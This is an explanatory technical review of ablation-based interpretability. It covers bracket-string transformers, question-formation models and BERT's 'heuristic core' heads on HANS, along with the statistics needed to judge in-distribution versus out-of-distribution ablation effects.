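Δ is 14.0 points. To judge how much of this could be luck in the choice of examples, the researcher needs a standard error. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working with the difference on each question when two models answer the same questions, as the intact and ablated models do here. If b answers go from right to wrong and g from wrong to right among n examples, his formula becomes, very nearly:

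SE(E) = √( [ (b + g)/n − ((b − g)/n)² ] / n )

This gives 0.37 points for ID and 1.44 for OOD. Treating the two OOD accuracies as coming from separate sets of strings would give 1.92, because it ignores that both models get many of the same strings right. The ID and OOD sets are separate, so their standard errors combine as √(0.37² + 1.44²), or 1.49 points. The 95% interval for Δ is 14.0 ± 1.96 × 1.49, or 11.1 to 16.9 points.

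McNemar's test, a standard paired test, uses only the answers that changed. If the ablation had no net effect, losses and gains should be about equally common. On OOD data they split 190 to 40, which would almost never happen by chance. On ID data they split 12 to 2. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 1.3% of the time, so the ID effect is probably real, but it is tiny.

These calculations assume independent examples. Randomly generated bracket strings are nearly independent, but matched pairs and sentences from a shared template are not. Evan Miller found that on one reading test with many questions per passage, accounting for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. A researcher who tests 1,188 components at the usual 5% level should also expect about 59 false positives if none of them has any effect. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods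 for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, argues for handling the pairing and the multiple comparisons together.

### Floors and ceilings

If a bracket model follows EQUAL-COUNT perfectly, its OOD accuracy is 0%, and no ablation can lower it. E_OOD is then zero or negative for every component, including those the model needs to count. Similarly, a model that gets 8% can lose at most 8 points. Researchers should therefore report the intact accuracies next to Δ.

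The limits of 0% and 100% also distort comparisons between accuracies well inside them. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a psychology paper, explains that an effect can differ between two conditions when measured in probabilities but be the same in both on an unbounded scale. The invented attention head is an example. On the bell-curve scale used for d′, ID accuracy falls from 2.65 to 2.20, and OOD accuracy from 0.92 to 0.44. The drops are nearly equal, at 0.45 and 0.48. On the log-odds scale, which is also common, the ID drop is larger, at 1.26 against 0.81.

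The 14-point difference has two possible explanations. The head may contribute more on OOD strings, or it may contribute equally to both kinds, but ID strings are so far from the threshold that removing its contribution rarely changes an answer. Testing more examples won't distinguish these explanations, but measuring how far the ablation moves the model's scores on each string might, because scores have no ceiling. The loss of accuracy is real in either case, and it may be all that matters to someone deciding whether the ablated model is safe to use, but it isn't good evidence that the head has a special role on shifted data.

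### Random components, repeated training and fresh data

If the network has narrower margins on unfamiliar inputs, removing almost any component may hurt OOD accuracy more than ID accuracy. One can control for this by ablating other components of the same kind and computing Δ for each. If other heads in the same layer typically give a Δ of 13 points, a Δ of 14 is unremarkable. Li and Subramani's random sets served this purpose for single datasets. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) develops the idea into a test of "partial necessity", in which removing the proposed circuit must do significantly more damage than removing a random one from a stated reference group. The choice of group determines how demanding the test is. Small networks may also have too few components for the comparison. The bracket models have at most 12 heads, so even the head with the largest Δ has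 a p-value of 1/12 at best, or about 8%, which misses the usual 5% threshold.

Repeating the training gets around that limit, but a stronger reason to do it is that OOD accuracy can vary widely between runs that differ only in random choices. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the language model BERT on the same sentence-pair task 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. ID accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On OOD pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The bracket study trained 15 models per setting, combining five sets of starting weights with three orderings of the data, and found that either factor could change OOD accuracy by more than 90 points.

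The standard error of 1.49 points doesn't measure this variation, because it describes one trained model. Suppose that 15 training runs give an average Δ of 14 points with a standard deviation of 20. The standard error across runs is then 20/√15, or 5.2 points, and the 95% interval is about 3 to 25 points. For researchers who can't train many models, *The MultiBERTs* (2021) provides 25 separately pre-trained copies of BERT and a resampling method for estimating uncertainty across them. Biderman, Khan and colleagues point out in *Position* (2026) that most circuit studies still examine a single model, often at a single stage of training.

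The third head in one training run has no particular relation to the third head in another, so researchers who compare repeated runs have to identify each component by what it does. The bracket study does this by classifying heads according to their attention patterns.

They also have to keep that choice separate from the final measurement. Suppose someone ablates 100 components that have no effect, estimates each one's effect with a standard error of 1.44 points, and reports the component with the largest OOD effect. On average, that component will appear to have an effect of about 3.6 points. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or double dipping, which means using the same data to select something and then to test it. Researchers can avoid this with a third dataset. They pick components on one OOD set, then measure E_OOD on a fresh OOD set made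 in the same way, and E_ID on ID data as before.

### Longer inputs, new words and irrelevant details

Many OOD test sets can't distinguish between the rules under study. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) sorts published tests into six types of generalisation and notes that the source of a shift determines how much control experimenters have, and therefore which conclusions they can draw.

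| Shift | Bracket example | What lower accuracy can show | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic set | Equal counts, broken nesting | Which of two named rules fits the answers better | Whether a third rule fits better still |
| Longer inputs | Strings of 60 brackets | The method doesn't extend to that length | Whether the rule or its execution is at fault |
| New vocabulary | Square brackets instead of round | The method is tied to certain symbols | Which method it is |
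| Changed irrelevant detail | More padding after the string | The answers depend on that detail | What else they depend on |

Whether a test set can separate two mechanisms depends on the rules they implement. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) considers training strings of 0s and 1s up to four symbols long, of which only 01 and 0011 are correct. A model can learn that the 1s must match the 0s before them, or it can memorise the two strings. A longer string, 000111, separates these possibilities. But a longer bracket string separates EQUAL-COUNT from NESTED only if its counts are equal and its nesting is broken. A head with a large ablation effect on long strings of the ID kind may simply help the model keep track of position.

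If a test uses new vocabulary, meaning symbols that were absent from training, the model's vectors for those symbols are close to arbitrary, and the model may fail before any rule comes into play. If it does, its accuracy is near chance with or without the component, so ablation has little effect whatever the component does.

Changing an irrelevant detail is a good way to test whether a model depends on it. In MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs, the word "never" often appears when one sentence contradicts the other. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, note that this correlation doesn't prove that a model trained on the data uses the word. They had a language model edit such clues out of the text while preserving the relation between the sentences, then checked whether the trained model's prediction changed. It changed for 9 of 10 clues in BERT but only 6 in RoBERTa, a similar model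 trained on the same pairs. Such edits show which clues a model uses, but not how it answers when a clue is missing.

A diagnostic set is more informative about rules, but only about rules that its designers thought of. HANS was designed to rule out some alternatives. For instance, all its sentences are plausible, because otherwise a model could have answered by plausibility alone. The bracket researchers designed their OOD strings to separate two rules and found a third, FIRST-SYMBOL, when they compared the models' answers string by string.

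## What did ablation show in models trained on bracket strings?

A network can answer every ID string in the bracket task correctly either by counting brackets or by checking how they nest, and only its answers to OOD strings show which it does. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (first version July 2025) uses this ambiguity to compare how the same ablation affects ID and OOD accuracy across many models. Five of its authors had already studied the task in a workshop paper, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), which argued that researchers can predict a model's OOD behaviour by observing its internals, without intervening on them.

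### 270 small transformers

The researchers trained transformers with one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. Each token's vector had only 64 entries. They also tried three strengths (0, 0.001 and 0.01) of weight decay, a training penalty that pulls weights towards zero unless larger values fit the data better. They trained each of the 18 combinations 15 times, producing 270 models.

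Each model was trained on a million strings, made up of 200,000 distinct strings repeated five times in different orders. The input is a start marker, the brackets and an end marker. Each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the model gives its answer at the end marker, where the whole string is available.

All 270 models reached at least 99% ID accuracy, but their OOD accuracy, scored against NESTED, ranged from 0% to 100%. Of the 66 models that scored exactly 0%, 61 have one layer and five have three. The 28 models that scored at least 90% all have two or three layers. Only three models answered False on every OOD string, the correct answer for all of them under NESTED.

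Depth and weight decay made the most difference to which rule models learned, while the number of heads made no significant difference. Two-layer models tended to learn NESTED, and three-layer models varied enormously. Weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer models towards EQUAL-COUNT but two-layer models towards NESTED, so it doesn't simply favour one rule as the simpler. The training data also matter, since Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, changed how many models learned each rule by re-weighting the training strings.

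Models that settled on the NESTED rule often did so long after their ID accuracy had levelled off, so tracking only ID accuracy during training would not have revealed the change of rule.

### The FIRST-SYMBOL models

The researchers plotted the models using t-SNE, which placed models with similar outputs on individual OOD strings close together. Most models fell into an EQUAL-COUNT cluster or a NESTED cluster, although many in the NESTED cluster followed the NESTED rule only approximately.

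A third, smaller cluster contains one-layer models that follow FIRST-SYMBOL on OOD strings, answering True whenever the string starts with an opening bracket. All of them come from the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay. The 60 one-layer models trained with weight decay all follow EQUAL-COUNT.

The researchers think the cause is a vestigial circuit, one that the model needed early in training but no longer needs. On this account, the model first learns to judge strings by their first symbol, then learns a better method and suppresses the old circuit on ID strings but not on OOD strings. Weight decay should erode a circuit that no longer helps, which would explain why the cluster disappears when models are trained with weight decay. Many one-layer models that end up following EQUAL-COUNT also go through periods when their OOD accuracy is about 55%, and saved copies from those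 periods judge almost every OOD string by its first symbol. The accuracy alone would not show this, because deeper models pass through the same range without following FIRST-SYMBOL.

However, a model could give all of these answers without suppressing anything, by following the rule "True if the counts are equal and the first symbol is an opening bracket". This rule is correct on every ID string, because nested strings always start with an opening bracket and all the other ID strings have unequal counts. On OOD strings the counts are always equal, so the first symbol decides the answer, as in FIRST-SYMBOL. The condition on the first symbol is also part of NESTED, which requires o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position, including j = 1.

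A model with this combined rule would apply it to both datasets. Its check on the first symbol would be redundant on ID strings, not suppressed. Weight decay could remove a redundant check as easily as a suppressed one, so the disappearance of the cluster fits both explanations. A researcher could try to distinguish them by testing whether the first symbol still shifts the model's score on ID strings, even where it doesn't change the answer.

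### Heads that track broken nesting

In the deeper models, the researchers looked at how each head distributes its attention at the end marker. They call position j a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones at that point, that is, if o(j) < c(j). Let a(j) be the weight that the head gives to position j. The head favours violations on a string if there is some threshold t > 0 such that:

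a(j) ≥ t exactly when o(j) < c(j)

It favours non-violations if there is a threshold such that:

a(j) ≥ t exactly when o(j) ≥ c(j)

These are strict conditions. To favour violations, a head must give every violation more weight than it gives any other bracket in the string.

For example, the OOD string `())(()` has three opening and three closing brackets, but the second closing bracket comes too early. The attention weights below are invented, and the rest of each head's attention goes to the start and end markers.

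| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| o(j) − c(j) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Violation | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Weight from a violation-detecting head | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Weight from a sign-matching head | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Only position 3 is a violation. With t = 0.1, the violation-detecting head picks out position 3 and the sign-matching head picks out all the other positions.

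Now add a closing bracket to the end, which gives `())(())`. The last position has o − c = −1, so positions 3 and 7 are both violations. A violation-detecting head still attends to the violations, but a sign-matching head now does too, because it attends more to whichever kind of position the string ends on. The longer string has unequal counts, so it belongs to the ID data.

The researchers assign a head to one of these types if it shows that type's behavior on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and non-violations. Nested strings contain no violations, so on ID data the classification depends only on strings that the model should reject. Among models with at least one head that tracks violations on ID strings, 81% have sign-matching heads, 9% have violation-detecting heads, 8% have both and 2% have neither.

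One-layer models can't do this reliably. Whether position 3 is a violation depends on positions 1 and 2, and a head at the end marker can use that information only if an earlier layer has recorded it at position 3.

Every OOD string has equal counts, so none ends on a violation. On OOD data, a sign-matching head therefore attends to everything except the violations. This is surprising in a model that follows NESTED, because the violations are the only evidence that an OOD string breaks the rule.

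### Making all the attention uniform

In the main ablation, the researchers made attention uniform in every head of a model at once. Ablating only the heads that track violations would have removed several attention patterns from some models and none from others, making the models harder to compare. But because the ablation removes all of a model's attention patterns together, a loss of accuracy in a model with a violation-detecting head could come from a different head.

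Ablation lowered in-distribution (ID) accuracy by only about half a percentage point, averaged over models. The appendix groups the models by the type of head they contain. The median change in each group was around 10 of the 1,000 ID strings, and the largest change was 77, among models with violation-detecting heads.

These ID effects are small but not always negligible. A model with 99% accuracy gets 10 strings in 1,000 wrong, so getting 10 more wrong would double its errors. In the most affected model, accuracy changed by 77 strings, or 7.7 percentage points, which would be hard to overlook in a study of that model alone.

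The same ablation often changed OOD accuracy substantially, and the direction depended on the type of head. Accuracy fell in models with violation-detecting heads, as one would expect if they had been using those heads to find broken nesting, and rose in models with sign-matching heads. Both types of head are more common in models that follow NESTED, even though these results suggest that sign-matching heads make models follow that rule less closely.

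The researchers repeated the experiment by replacing each head's attention with its average pattern over the dataset, and again by ablating one head at a time. Both versions gave the same general result, although the effects of single heads were smaller. For the single-head version, they plotted the head with the largest OOD effect in each model. Choosing the largest of up to 12 effects exaggerates its size, but doesn't by itself explain why the two types of head have opposite effects.

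### A correlation of 0.24

Across models, the ablation's effects on ID and OOD strings have a correlation of 0.24, which is weak but unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). If the relation is linear, a model's ID effect accounts for about 6% of the variation in OOD effects (0.24² ≈ 0.058). How much the ablation hurts a model on ID strings is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on OOD strings.

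The weak correlation may understate how closely the underlying mechanisms are related on the two datasets. Most ID effects are close to zero, and measurement error matters more when the true differences are small. If an ablation changes ten answers in 1,000, the standard error of its effect is about 0.3 points, which is more than half the average effect. Pooling the models also hides some structure. If larger ID losses go with larger OOD losses in one group of models and larger OOD gains in another, the correlation across all of them can be weak even when it is strong within each group.

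Whatever the reason for the weak correlation, ranking models by E_ID would still be a poor guide to their ranking by E_OOD.

### Which data define the head type?

The opposite OOD effects appear when the researchers classify heads by their attention on OOD strings. Classifying the heads by their attention on ID strings gives a different picture:

| Data used to classify the heads | Violation-detecting heads | Sign-matching heads |
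|---|---|---|
| ID strings | Ablation tends to lower OOD accuracy | Ablation tends to lower OOD accuracy |
| OOD strings | Ablation lowers OOD accuracy | Ablation raises OOD accuracy |

One reason is that some heads change type. Of the heads that detect violations on ID strings, 77% also detect them on OOD strings. But the heads that are sign-matching on ID strings are a mixed group, because some of them detect violations on OOD strings.

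So the finding that sign-matching heads suppress NESTED applies only to heads that ignore violations on the OOD strings. A researcher with only ID strings could find a sign-matching head but could not tell from its type whether ablating it would raise or lower OOD accuracy.

The researchers rejected the idea that sign-matching heads, like the supposed FIRST-SYMBOL circuit, are left over from early training. Weight decay should have removed any leftovers, but heads that are sign-matching on OOD strings are more common in models trained with it. They suggest instead that the heads are either by-products of learning NESTED or useful parts that malfunction on OOD data.

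A malfunction is easy to imagine given the training data, because no training string has both equal counts and a violation. Such strings are OOD by definition. A model could therefore reject every bad training string by its counts, and a head that ignored violations when a string ended well would not have lowered its training accuracy. The OOD strings are the first on which ignoring those violations leads to a wrong answer.

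### More accurate, or more inclined to answer False?

The correct answer for every out-of-distribution string is False, so the gain in models with sign-matching heads could come from better detection of violations or just from a higher threshold for answering True.

The ID results are not precise enough to rule out a higher threshold. Suppose a model answers True on 99% of nested strings and 50% of OOD strings, and its scores for the two kinds follow bell curves with the same spread. If every score drops by the same amount, just enough for the model to answer True on 97% of nested strings, it will answer True on only 33% of OOD strings, so its OOD accuracy will rise from 50% to 67%. Its accuracy on nested strings will fall by only two percentage points, or 10 of the 500 nested strings in the ID test set, which is about the median ID change that the researchers found.

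For a threshold shift to also explain the fall in accuracy in models with violation-detecting heads, the ablation would have to make those models more likely to answer True and models with sign-matching heads more likely to answer False. This is possible, since the two types of head may contribute different amounts to the score when their attention becomes uniform, but it is an extra assumption. Disrupting a head that finds violations would be expected to lower OOD accuracy without that assumption.

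The gain could also be a real improvement. On an OOD string, a sign-matching head attends to the positions where the nesting looks fine and passes that information on. Uniform attention puts the violations back into the average, which gives later layers some evidence that the string is invalid. A nested string has no violations, so its score should change much less.

If the gain comes from a shifted threshold, the scores of nested and OOD strings should fall by similar amounts. If it comes from the ablation exposing violations that the head had ignored, the scores of OOD strings should fall much further. Computing AUROC for nested against OOD strings before and after the ablation could distinguish the two explanations. Pooled ID accuracy can't, because it mixes nested strings with strings of unequal count.

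### Turning statements into questions

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* also studies models that turn English statements into yes/no questions. This task is closer to ordinary language, and the right answer varies from one OOD example to the next. In ID statements such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the first auxiliary is also the main one. In OOD statements the two differ, so moving the first auxiliary to the front (the linear rule) gives a different question from moving the main one (the hierarchical rule).

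The 79 models in this experiment are much larger than the bracket models, with six layers, eight heads per layer and about 19 million weights each. They differ essentially only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. All of them reach perfect ID accuracy. The OOD measure is the average probability that a model assigns to the main auxiliary at the start of the question, so it can fall even when the model's top prediction stays the same.

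The researchers looked for heads in the first three layers that attend to the main auxiliary when the model begins the question. They counted a head if it gave the main auxiliary more than 0.2 of its attention on at least 80% of in-distribution examples. They found at least one such head in 59 models, and those models were more likely to follow the hierarchical rule.

They then ablated the qualifying heads in all 59 models, using both average attention patterns and uniform attention. The results for all qualifying heads together were:

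| Ablation | Mean change in OOD measure | 95% interval | Change in ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention pattern | +0.2 points | −0.4 to +0.9 | 0 |
| Uniform attention | −0.7 points | −2.0 to +0.4 | 0 |

Neither OOD change is statistically distinguishable from zero. Ablating the heads one at a time gave mean changes of +0.1 and −0.4 points. The heads help identify models that follow the hierarchical rule, but on average the models didn't depend on these heads' attention patterns to apply it.

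The way the researchers identified the heads complicates this result. The main auxiliary is always the first auxiliary in ID data, so their criterion can rule out heads that look for the last auxiliary but can't distinguish heads that look for the main auxiliary from heads that look for the first. Some of the ablated heads may therefore attend to the wrong auxiliary on OOD statements. If ablation helped models with such heads and harmed others, the average effect could be close to zero even though individual models changed.

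Another difference is that the researchers altered only the qualifying heads in the question models, out of 48 in each model, but every head in the bracket models. A null result after removing a few attention patterns therefore isn't directly comparable with a large effect after removing all of them.

The researchers describe the split between what a head predicts and what it causes in the bracket models as "a proof of existence", and don't claim that sign-matching heads illustrate a general law. This caution seems right, particularly because the setting where ablation raised OOD accuracy is the one where every OOD answer is False. They found no comparable reversal in the question setting, where the answers vary.

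### How weak is the evidence from a null result?

From the bracket experiments, the researchers infer that a negative ablation result, one in which removing a mechanism does no harm, is weak evidence against that mechanism. How weak it is depends on how likely the null result would have been if the model did use the mechanism:

P(no effect, if the model uses the mechanism) / P(no effect, if it doesn't)

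The null result is strong evidence against the mechanism if this ratio is close to 0, but almost uninformative if it is close to 1.

For a nesting check tested on ID bracket strings, the ratio should be close to 1. Counting alone gives the right answer on every ID string, so a model that can count may keep its accuracy whether or not it also checks nesting. The bracket models are good evidence for the researchers' inference in this case, because the same ablation had little effect on ID strings but large effects on OOD strings.

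The ratio should be lower on a diagnostic set, where the alternative rule gives the wrong answer. The null result for question formation comes from such a set, and it holds for two types of ablation and a measure finer than accuracy. The intervals rule out an average loss of much more than two points. This is meaningful evidence that the models, taken together, don't depend on those attention patterns, although other heads may supply the same information.

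The researchers suggest redundancy as the general explanation, since their models may contain many backup circuits that compensate for an ablation on ID data but become unreliable on OOD data. In the bracket experiment, every head had uniform attention at the same time, so no other head's selective attention could have taken over. Whatever preserved ID accuracy had to work with plain averages and the feed-forward layers. A plain average is enough to compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the surviving method may just be counting brackets rather than a backup for checking nesting.

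A null result under uniform attention also doesn't show that the model can work without the head. Replacing the head's whole output would test that stronger claim.

If this inference is applied too broadly, an unseen backup can explain away any null result, and no ablation could count against a proposed mechanism. One remedy, in line with Leavitt and Morcos's demand for falsifiable hypotheses, is to state beforehand which inputs the backup should fail on. For a violation-detecting head, those inputs would be strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but broken nesting. If ablating the head had no effect on those strings either, someone who still believed that the model depended on it would need to identify the backup and ablate both together.

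## What did removing attention heads show in fine-tuned language models?

The bracket models are tiny, and the main experiment on them changed every attention head at once. About a year earlier, in 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues reported a larger effect from removing a single head from BERT, a model with about 125 million parameters and 144 heads. BERT was already trained on general text, and they fine-tuned it by training it further on one task. Removing one head lowered accuracy on the task by 0.4 points and accuracy on one kind of shifted data by 41.3 points.

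### Word overlap as a shortcut

The main task was MNLI, in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Answering "entailed" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first is a heuristic that works for many MNLI pairs. HANS is a diagnostic set for this heuristic and two stricter versions of it. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) calls the stricter versions the subsequence heuristic, which requires the second sentence to be an unbroken stretch of the first, and the constituent heuristic, which requires it to be a complete phrase or clause of the first.

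Bhaskar and colleagues concentrated on the four types of HANS pair that BERT handled best. In all four, the first sentence does not entail the second:

| Type | First sentence | Second sentence | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | The doctor advised the president. | The president advised the doctor. | 86.7% |
| Preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 73.5% |
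| "If" clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The actor ran. | 33.0% |
| Verb clause | The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted. | The tourists shouted. | 33.4% |

The first two types test the overlap heuristic, and the last two test the constituent heuristic. HANS has only two labels, so "contradicts" and "neither" both count as "not entailed". A model guessing at random among its three answers would be right about 67% of the time. BERT's 33% on the clause pairs is far below that, so it was still following the heuristic on most of them.

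The second task was QQP, in which the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Its diagnostic set, PAWS, contains pairs such as "How are noble gases stable?" and "How are stable gases noble?" Of the 12,663 pairs, the researchers used only the 8,696 in which the two questions differ in meaning. BERT scored 91.2% on QQP and 14.8% on these pairs.

### Pruning as an ablation test

Pruning permanently removes parts of a network, usually to make it smaller or faster. Bhaskar and colleagues used it as a sufficiency test, to find which attention heads and feed-forward layers could reproduce the model's answers without the rest.

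Each head and each feed-forward layer gets a switch. At 1 the unit works normally, and at 0 its average output over the training data replaces its actual output. Gradient descent can't adjust a switch that has only two positions, so the search uses values in between and rounds them at the end. It adjusts the switches to keep the pruned model's predictions close to the intact model's while removing a chosen share of the units. The network's weights stay fixed. The search is partly random, so 12 runs give 12 different subnetworks of the same model. None of the runs removed a feed-forward layer, although the search allowed it, so the subnetworks differ only in their heads.

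With half the units removed, all 12 subnetworks stayed within about three points of the intact model on MNLI, but their accuracy on the "if" pairs ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. They also failed on different kinds of examples. One scored 41.4% on swaps and 18.0% on "if" pairs, while another scored 19.5% on swaps and 50.2% on "if" pairs. The second subnetwork scored 17 points above the intact model on "if" pairs and 67 points below it on swaps. Someone checking only MNLI accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either subnetwork.

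With 70% of units removed, accuracy on nearly every type of HANS pair fell almost to zero, while MNLI accuracy was still 74–76%. This contrast is less striking because MNLI accuracy had also fallen by seven to nine points. HANS accuracy declined gradually as more units were removed, and no subnetwork with more than 30% removed matched the intact model. Results for QQP and PAWS followed the same pattern.

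### Removing one head at a time

Nine heads appeared in every MNLI subnetwork, including those that failed on HANS. If each of the 12 sparsest subnetworks had kept a random 30% of the model's 144 heads, they would have shared about 0.00008 heads on average (144 × 0.3¹²). Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine heads the heuristic core, and they removed them one at a time from the full model.

The table gives the ablation effects, in percentage points, for five of the nine. Head 4.0 is head 0 in layer 4, with layers and heads both numbered from zero.

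| Removed | MNLI | Swap | Preposition | "If" clause | Verb clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average head outside the core | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| 4.0 | 0.4 | 41.3 | 31.7 | 11.8 | 20.7 |
| 3.7 | −0.2 | 18.1 | 13.3 | 4.8 | 10.4 |
| 2.5 | −0.1 | 16.4 | 14.9 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| 8.11 | 2.3 | −1.6 | −3.0 | −4.6 | −0.7 |
| 10.10 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.3 | −8.1 | −5.4 |
| 2.5, 3.7 and 4.0 together | 2.9 | 83.1 | 62.4 | 12.9 | 28.7 |

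For head 4.0, the difference between the swap effect and the MNLI effect is 40.9 points. For the average head outside the core it is 0.4, so losing a head doesn't generally make BERT worse at swaps. Chance is also an implausible explanation. Each HANS type has 1,000 pairs, which gives the 41.3-point swap effect a standard error of about 1.9, even ignoring that both models answered the same pairs. The pairs come from templates, as *Lost in Inference* (2024) describes, so the true error is probably larger, but not by enough to change that conclusion.

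Ranking these heads by their effect on MNLI would put 8.11 and 10.10 at the top, yet removing either one raises average accuracy on the four HANS types by about 2.5 points. Heads 3.7 and 2.5 would look slightly harmful in the same ranking, although BERT depends heavily on them for swaps.

Removing heads 2.5, 3.7 and 4.0 together lowers accuracy on swaps from 86.7% to 3.6%, but accuracy on MNLI only from 83.3% to 80.4%. All three heads connect words that occur in both sentences, which suggests why a head that serves the overlap heuristic could also be needed to overcome it. A network has to match "doctor" with "doctor" and "president" with "president" before it can detect that the two have changed places. The attention pattern alone doesn't predict the effect, though, because head 8.11 also connects repeated words, and removing it improves accuracy on all four types.

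Pruning also shows that heads 2.5 and 3.7 matter on in-distribution data. Removing either one alone slightly raises MNLI accuracy, but every search for a subnetwork that preserves MNLI predictions kept both. Other heads apparently make up for the loss of one of them, but can't when most heads are gone.

On the paraphrase task, removing head 4.0 lowered accuracy by one point on QQP and from 14.8% to 3.3% on PAWS. Five of the eight heads in the QQP core are also in the MNLI core, so BERT may have learned to match repeated words before fine-tuning, though the researchers didn't test this. They also didn't report an average for other heads on this task, which makes the PAWS result harder to judge. In RoBERTa, which does much better on HANS, Bhaskar and colleagues found smaller effects of the same kind. Removing its most important core head left MNLI accuracy unchanged but lowered accuracy by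 9.6 points on swaps and 19.3 on preposition pairs.

### Do the losses add up?

Bhaskar and colleagues describe the losses from removing core heads as more than additive, and take this as a sign that heads outside the core rely on them. Their own figures support the description for only two of the four types:

| | Sum of the three separate losses | Loss from removing all three |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | 75.8 | 83.1 |
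| Preposition | 59.9 | 62.4 |
| "If" clause | 21.1 | 12.9 |
| Verb clause | 40.9 | 28.7 |

Even for preposition pairs, the excess of 2.5 points could easily be chance, since its standard error would be about four points if the accuracies used to calculate it were independent. The excess for swaps is 7.3 points, with a standard error of about 3.4 on the same assumption.

For verb clauses, the shortfall arises because accuracy can't fall below 0%. BERT gets only 33.4% of these pairs right, so it can't lose 40.9 points. On the log-odds scale, which has no floor, the separate losses sum to 2.24 and the joint loss is 2.32, so the losses are almost exactly additive. The "if" pairs are a real exception to this additivity, because removing all three heads lowers accuracy barely more than removing head 4.0 alone, even though BERT still had 21.2% accuracy left to lose.

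If the three heads act as backups for one another, removing them together could lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate losses. The MNLI results fit this explanation, since the separate losses sum to 0.1 points and the joint loss is 2.9 points. A joint loss larger than the sum therefore wouldn't by itself show that other heads read the core's output.

### A shared core or competing subnetworks

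BERT's MNLI accuracy levels off early in fine-tuning, but its HANS accuracy starts to rise much later. This resembles grokking, in which a network's accuracy on new examples rises suddenly, long after it has learned to answer its training examples perfectly. One explanation of grokking is that two subnetworks compete to determine the output.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, developed this account with a network of 1,000 neurons. Its input is a list of 40 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the numbers in three fixed positions. The network has to learn these positions from 1,000 examples. At first it needs a large share of its neurons to make its predictions, and its accuracy on new examples is near chance. When that accuracy jumps to 100%, six or eight neurons are enough to reproduce its predictions. The weights of those neurons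 grow rapidly just before the jump, while those of the other neurons shrink. Merrill and colleagues conclude that a small subnetwork that generalises has replaced a large one that does not.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested two predictions of this account in BERT, and neither held. The first was that subnetworks that generalise differently should have few parts in common, but they shared nine heads, which were already present in the subnetworks from just before HANS accuracy began to rise. The second was that the number of units needed to match the model should fall as it begins to generalise, but the number rose steeply for HANS and stayed roughly level for MNLI. They conclude that BERT first learns a core of heads that compute simple features such as word overlap, and later adds heads that use the core's output to recognise exceptions. In terms of the earlier "and" circuit, the core is necessary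 but not sufficient for generalising.

The rise in size is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two studies measure size differently. Merrill and colleagues require the smaller network to give the same answer as the full one on every input, while Bhaskar and colleagues require only that its accuracy be within three points of the full network's. Early in fine-tuning, BERT gets almost every one of these HANS pairs wrong, and a small subnetwork that calls everything "entailed" would match it, so the size could hardly have fallen from there. The final size is stronger evidence, since a sparse generalising subnetwork should have been able to match the full model on HANS with far fewer than 70% of the units. However, the searches rewarded agreement with the full model on its original task, so they did not specifically favour subnetworks that were good at HANS.

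Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) did search for each rule separately in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, and their results are closer to the competing account. They trained small transformers on tasks such as turning statements into questions, where a linear and a hierarchical rule both fit the training data. By pruning a single model, they found one subnetwork that followed the linear rule and another that followed the hierarchical rule. Both persisted throughout training, even when the whole model mostly followed one rule. When the researchers added training examples that only the hierarchical rule could explain, they no longer found separate subnetworks for the two rules. Ambiguous data therefore seems to preserve the subnetwork for the rule that the whole model mostly doesn't follow.

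Rules can also compete while sharing heads. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences containing two handwritten characters with labels, then a third character to label. The network can copy the label of the matching character, or it can find in the sequence the label it learned for that character during training. Both strategies work on every training sequence, but swapping the two labels makes them give opposite answers. The network copied at first and later switched to using learned labels. Replacing the second layer of earlier versions with the one from the end of training hardly changed their behaviour, except at the very start of training. Both strategies therefore used nearly the same second-layer heads, and the switch came from the first layer. So the nine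 shared heads in BERT don't rule out competition between the rules that use them.

Removing a core head from BERT also can't show how the head contributes, because it deletes both the head's signal to later heads and its direct contribution to the answer. A better test of the shared-core account would block the core's output to later heads but keep its direct contribution. If swap accuracy stayed high, that would be evidence against the claim that other heads build on the core.

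### The entailed half of HANS

The BERT ablations cover only the "not entailed" pairs, so the lower scores could mean that BERT became worse at detecting swaps or that it became more likely to answer "entailed" in general.

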